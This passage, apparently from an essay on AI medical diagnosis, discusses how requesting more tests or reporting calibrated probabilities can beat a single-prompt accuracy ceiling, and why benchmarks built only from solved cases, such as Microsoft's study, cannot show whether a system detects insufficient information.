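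A diagnosis can be more accurate than the ceiling for a single prompt if the model gets more information. Majumdar distinguishes missing information that someone could supply from matters of taste that have no correct answer, and puts medical diagnosis in the first group because more tests can help. If a blood test always distinguished A from B, adding its result would raise the ceiling to 100%. This is the best argument for systems such as MAI-DxO, which can request missing information. When no such test is available, a model can still be useful by reporting a calibrated 80% probability instead of confidently naming one disease.

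Medicine doesn't fit Majumdar's category perfectly, though. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis, so even complete records would not settle whether some patients had it. The hard cases in Microsoft's study all had a final diagnosis published by the journal, but in everyday practice some patients recover before anyone finds out what was wrong. A test made up of solved cases can't show whether a system would detect when it has too little information.
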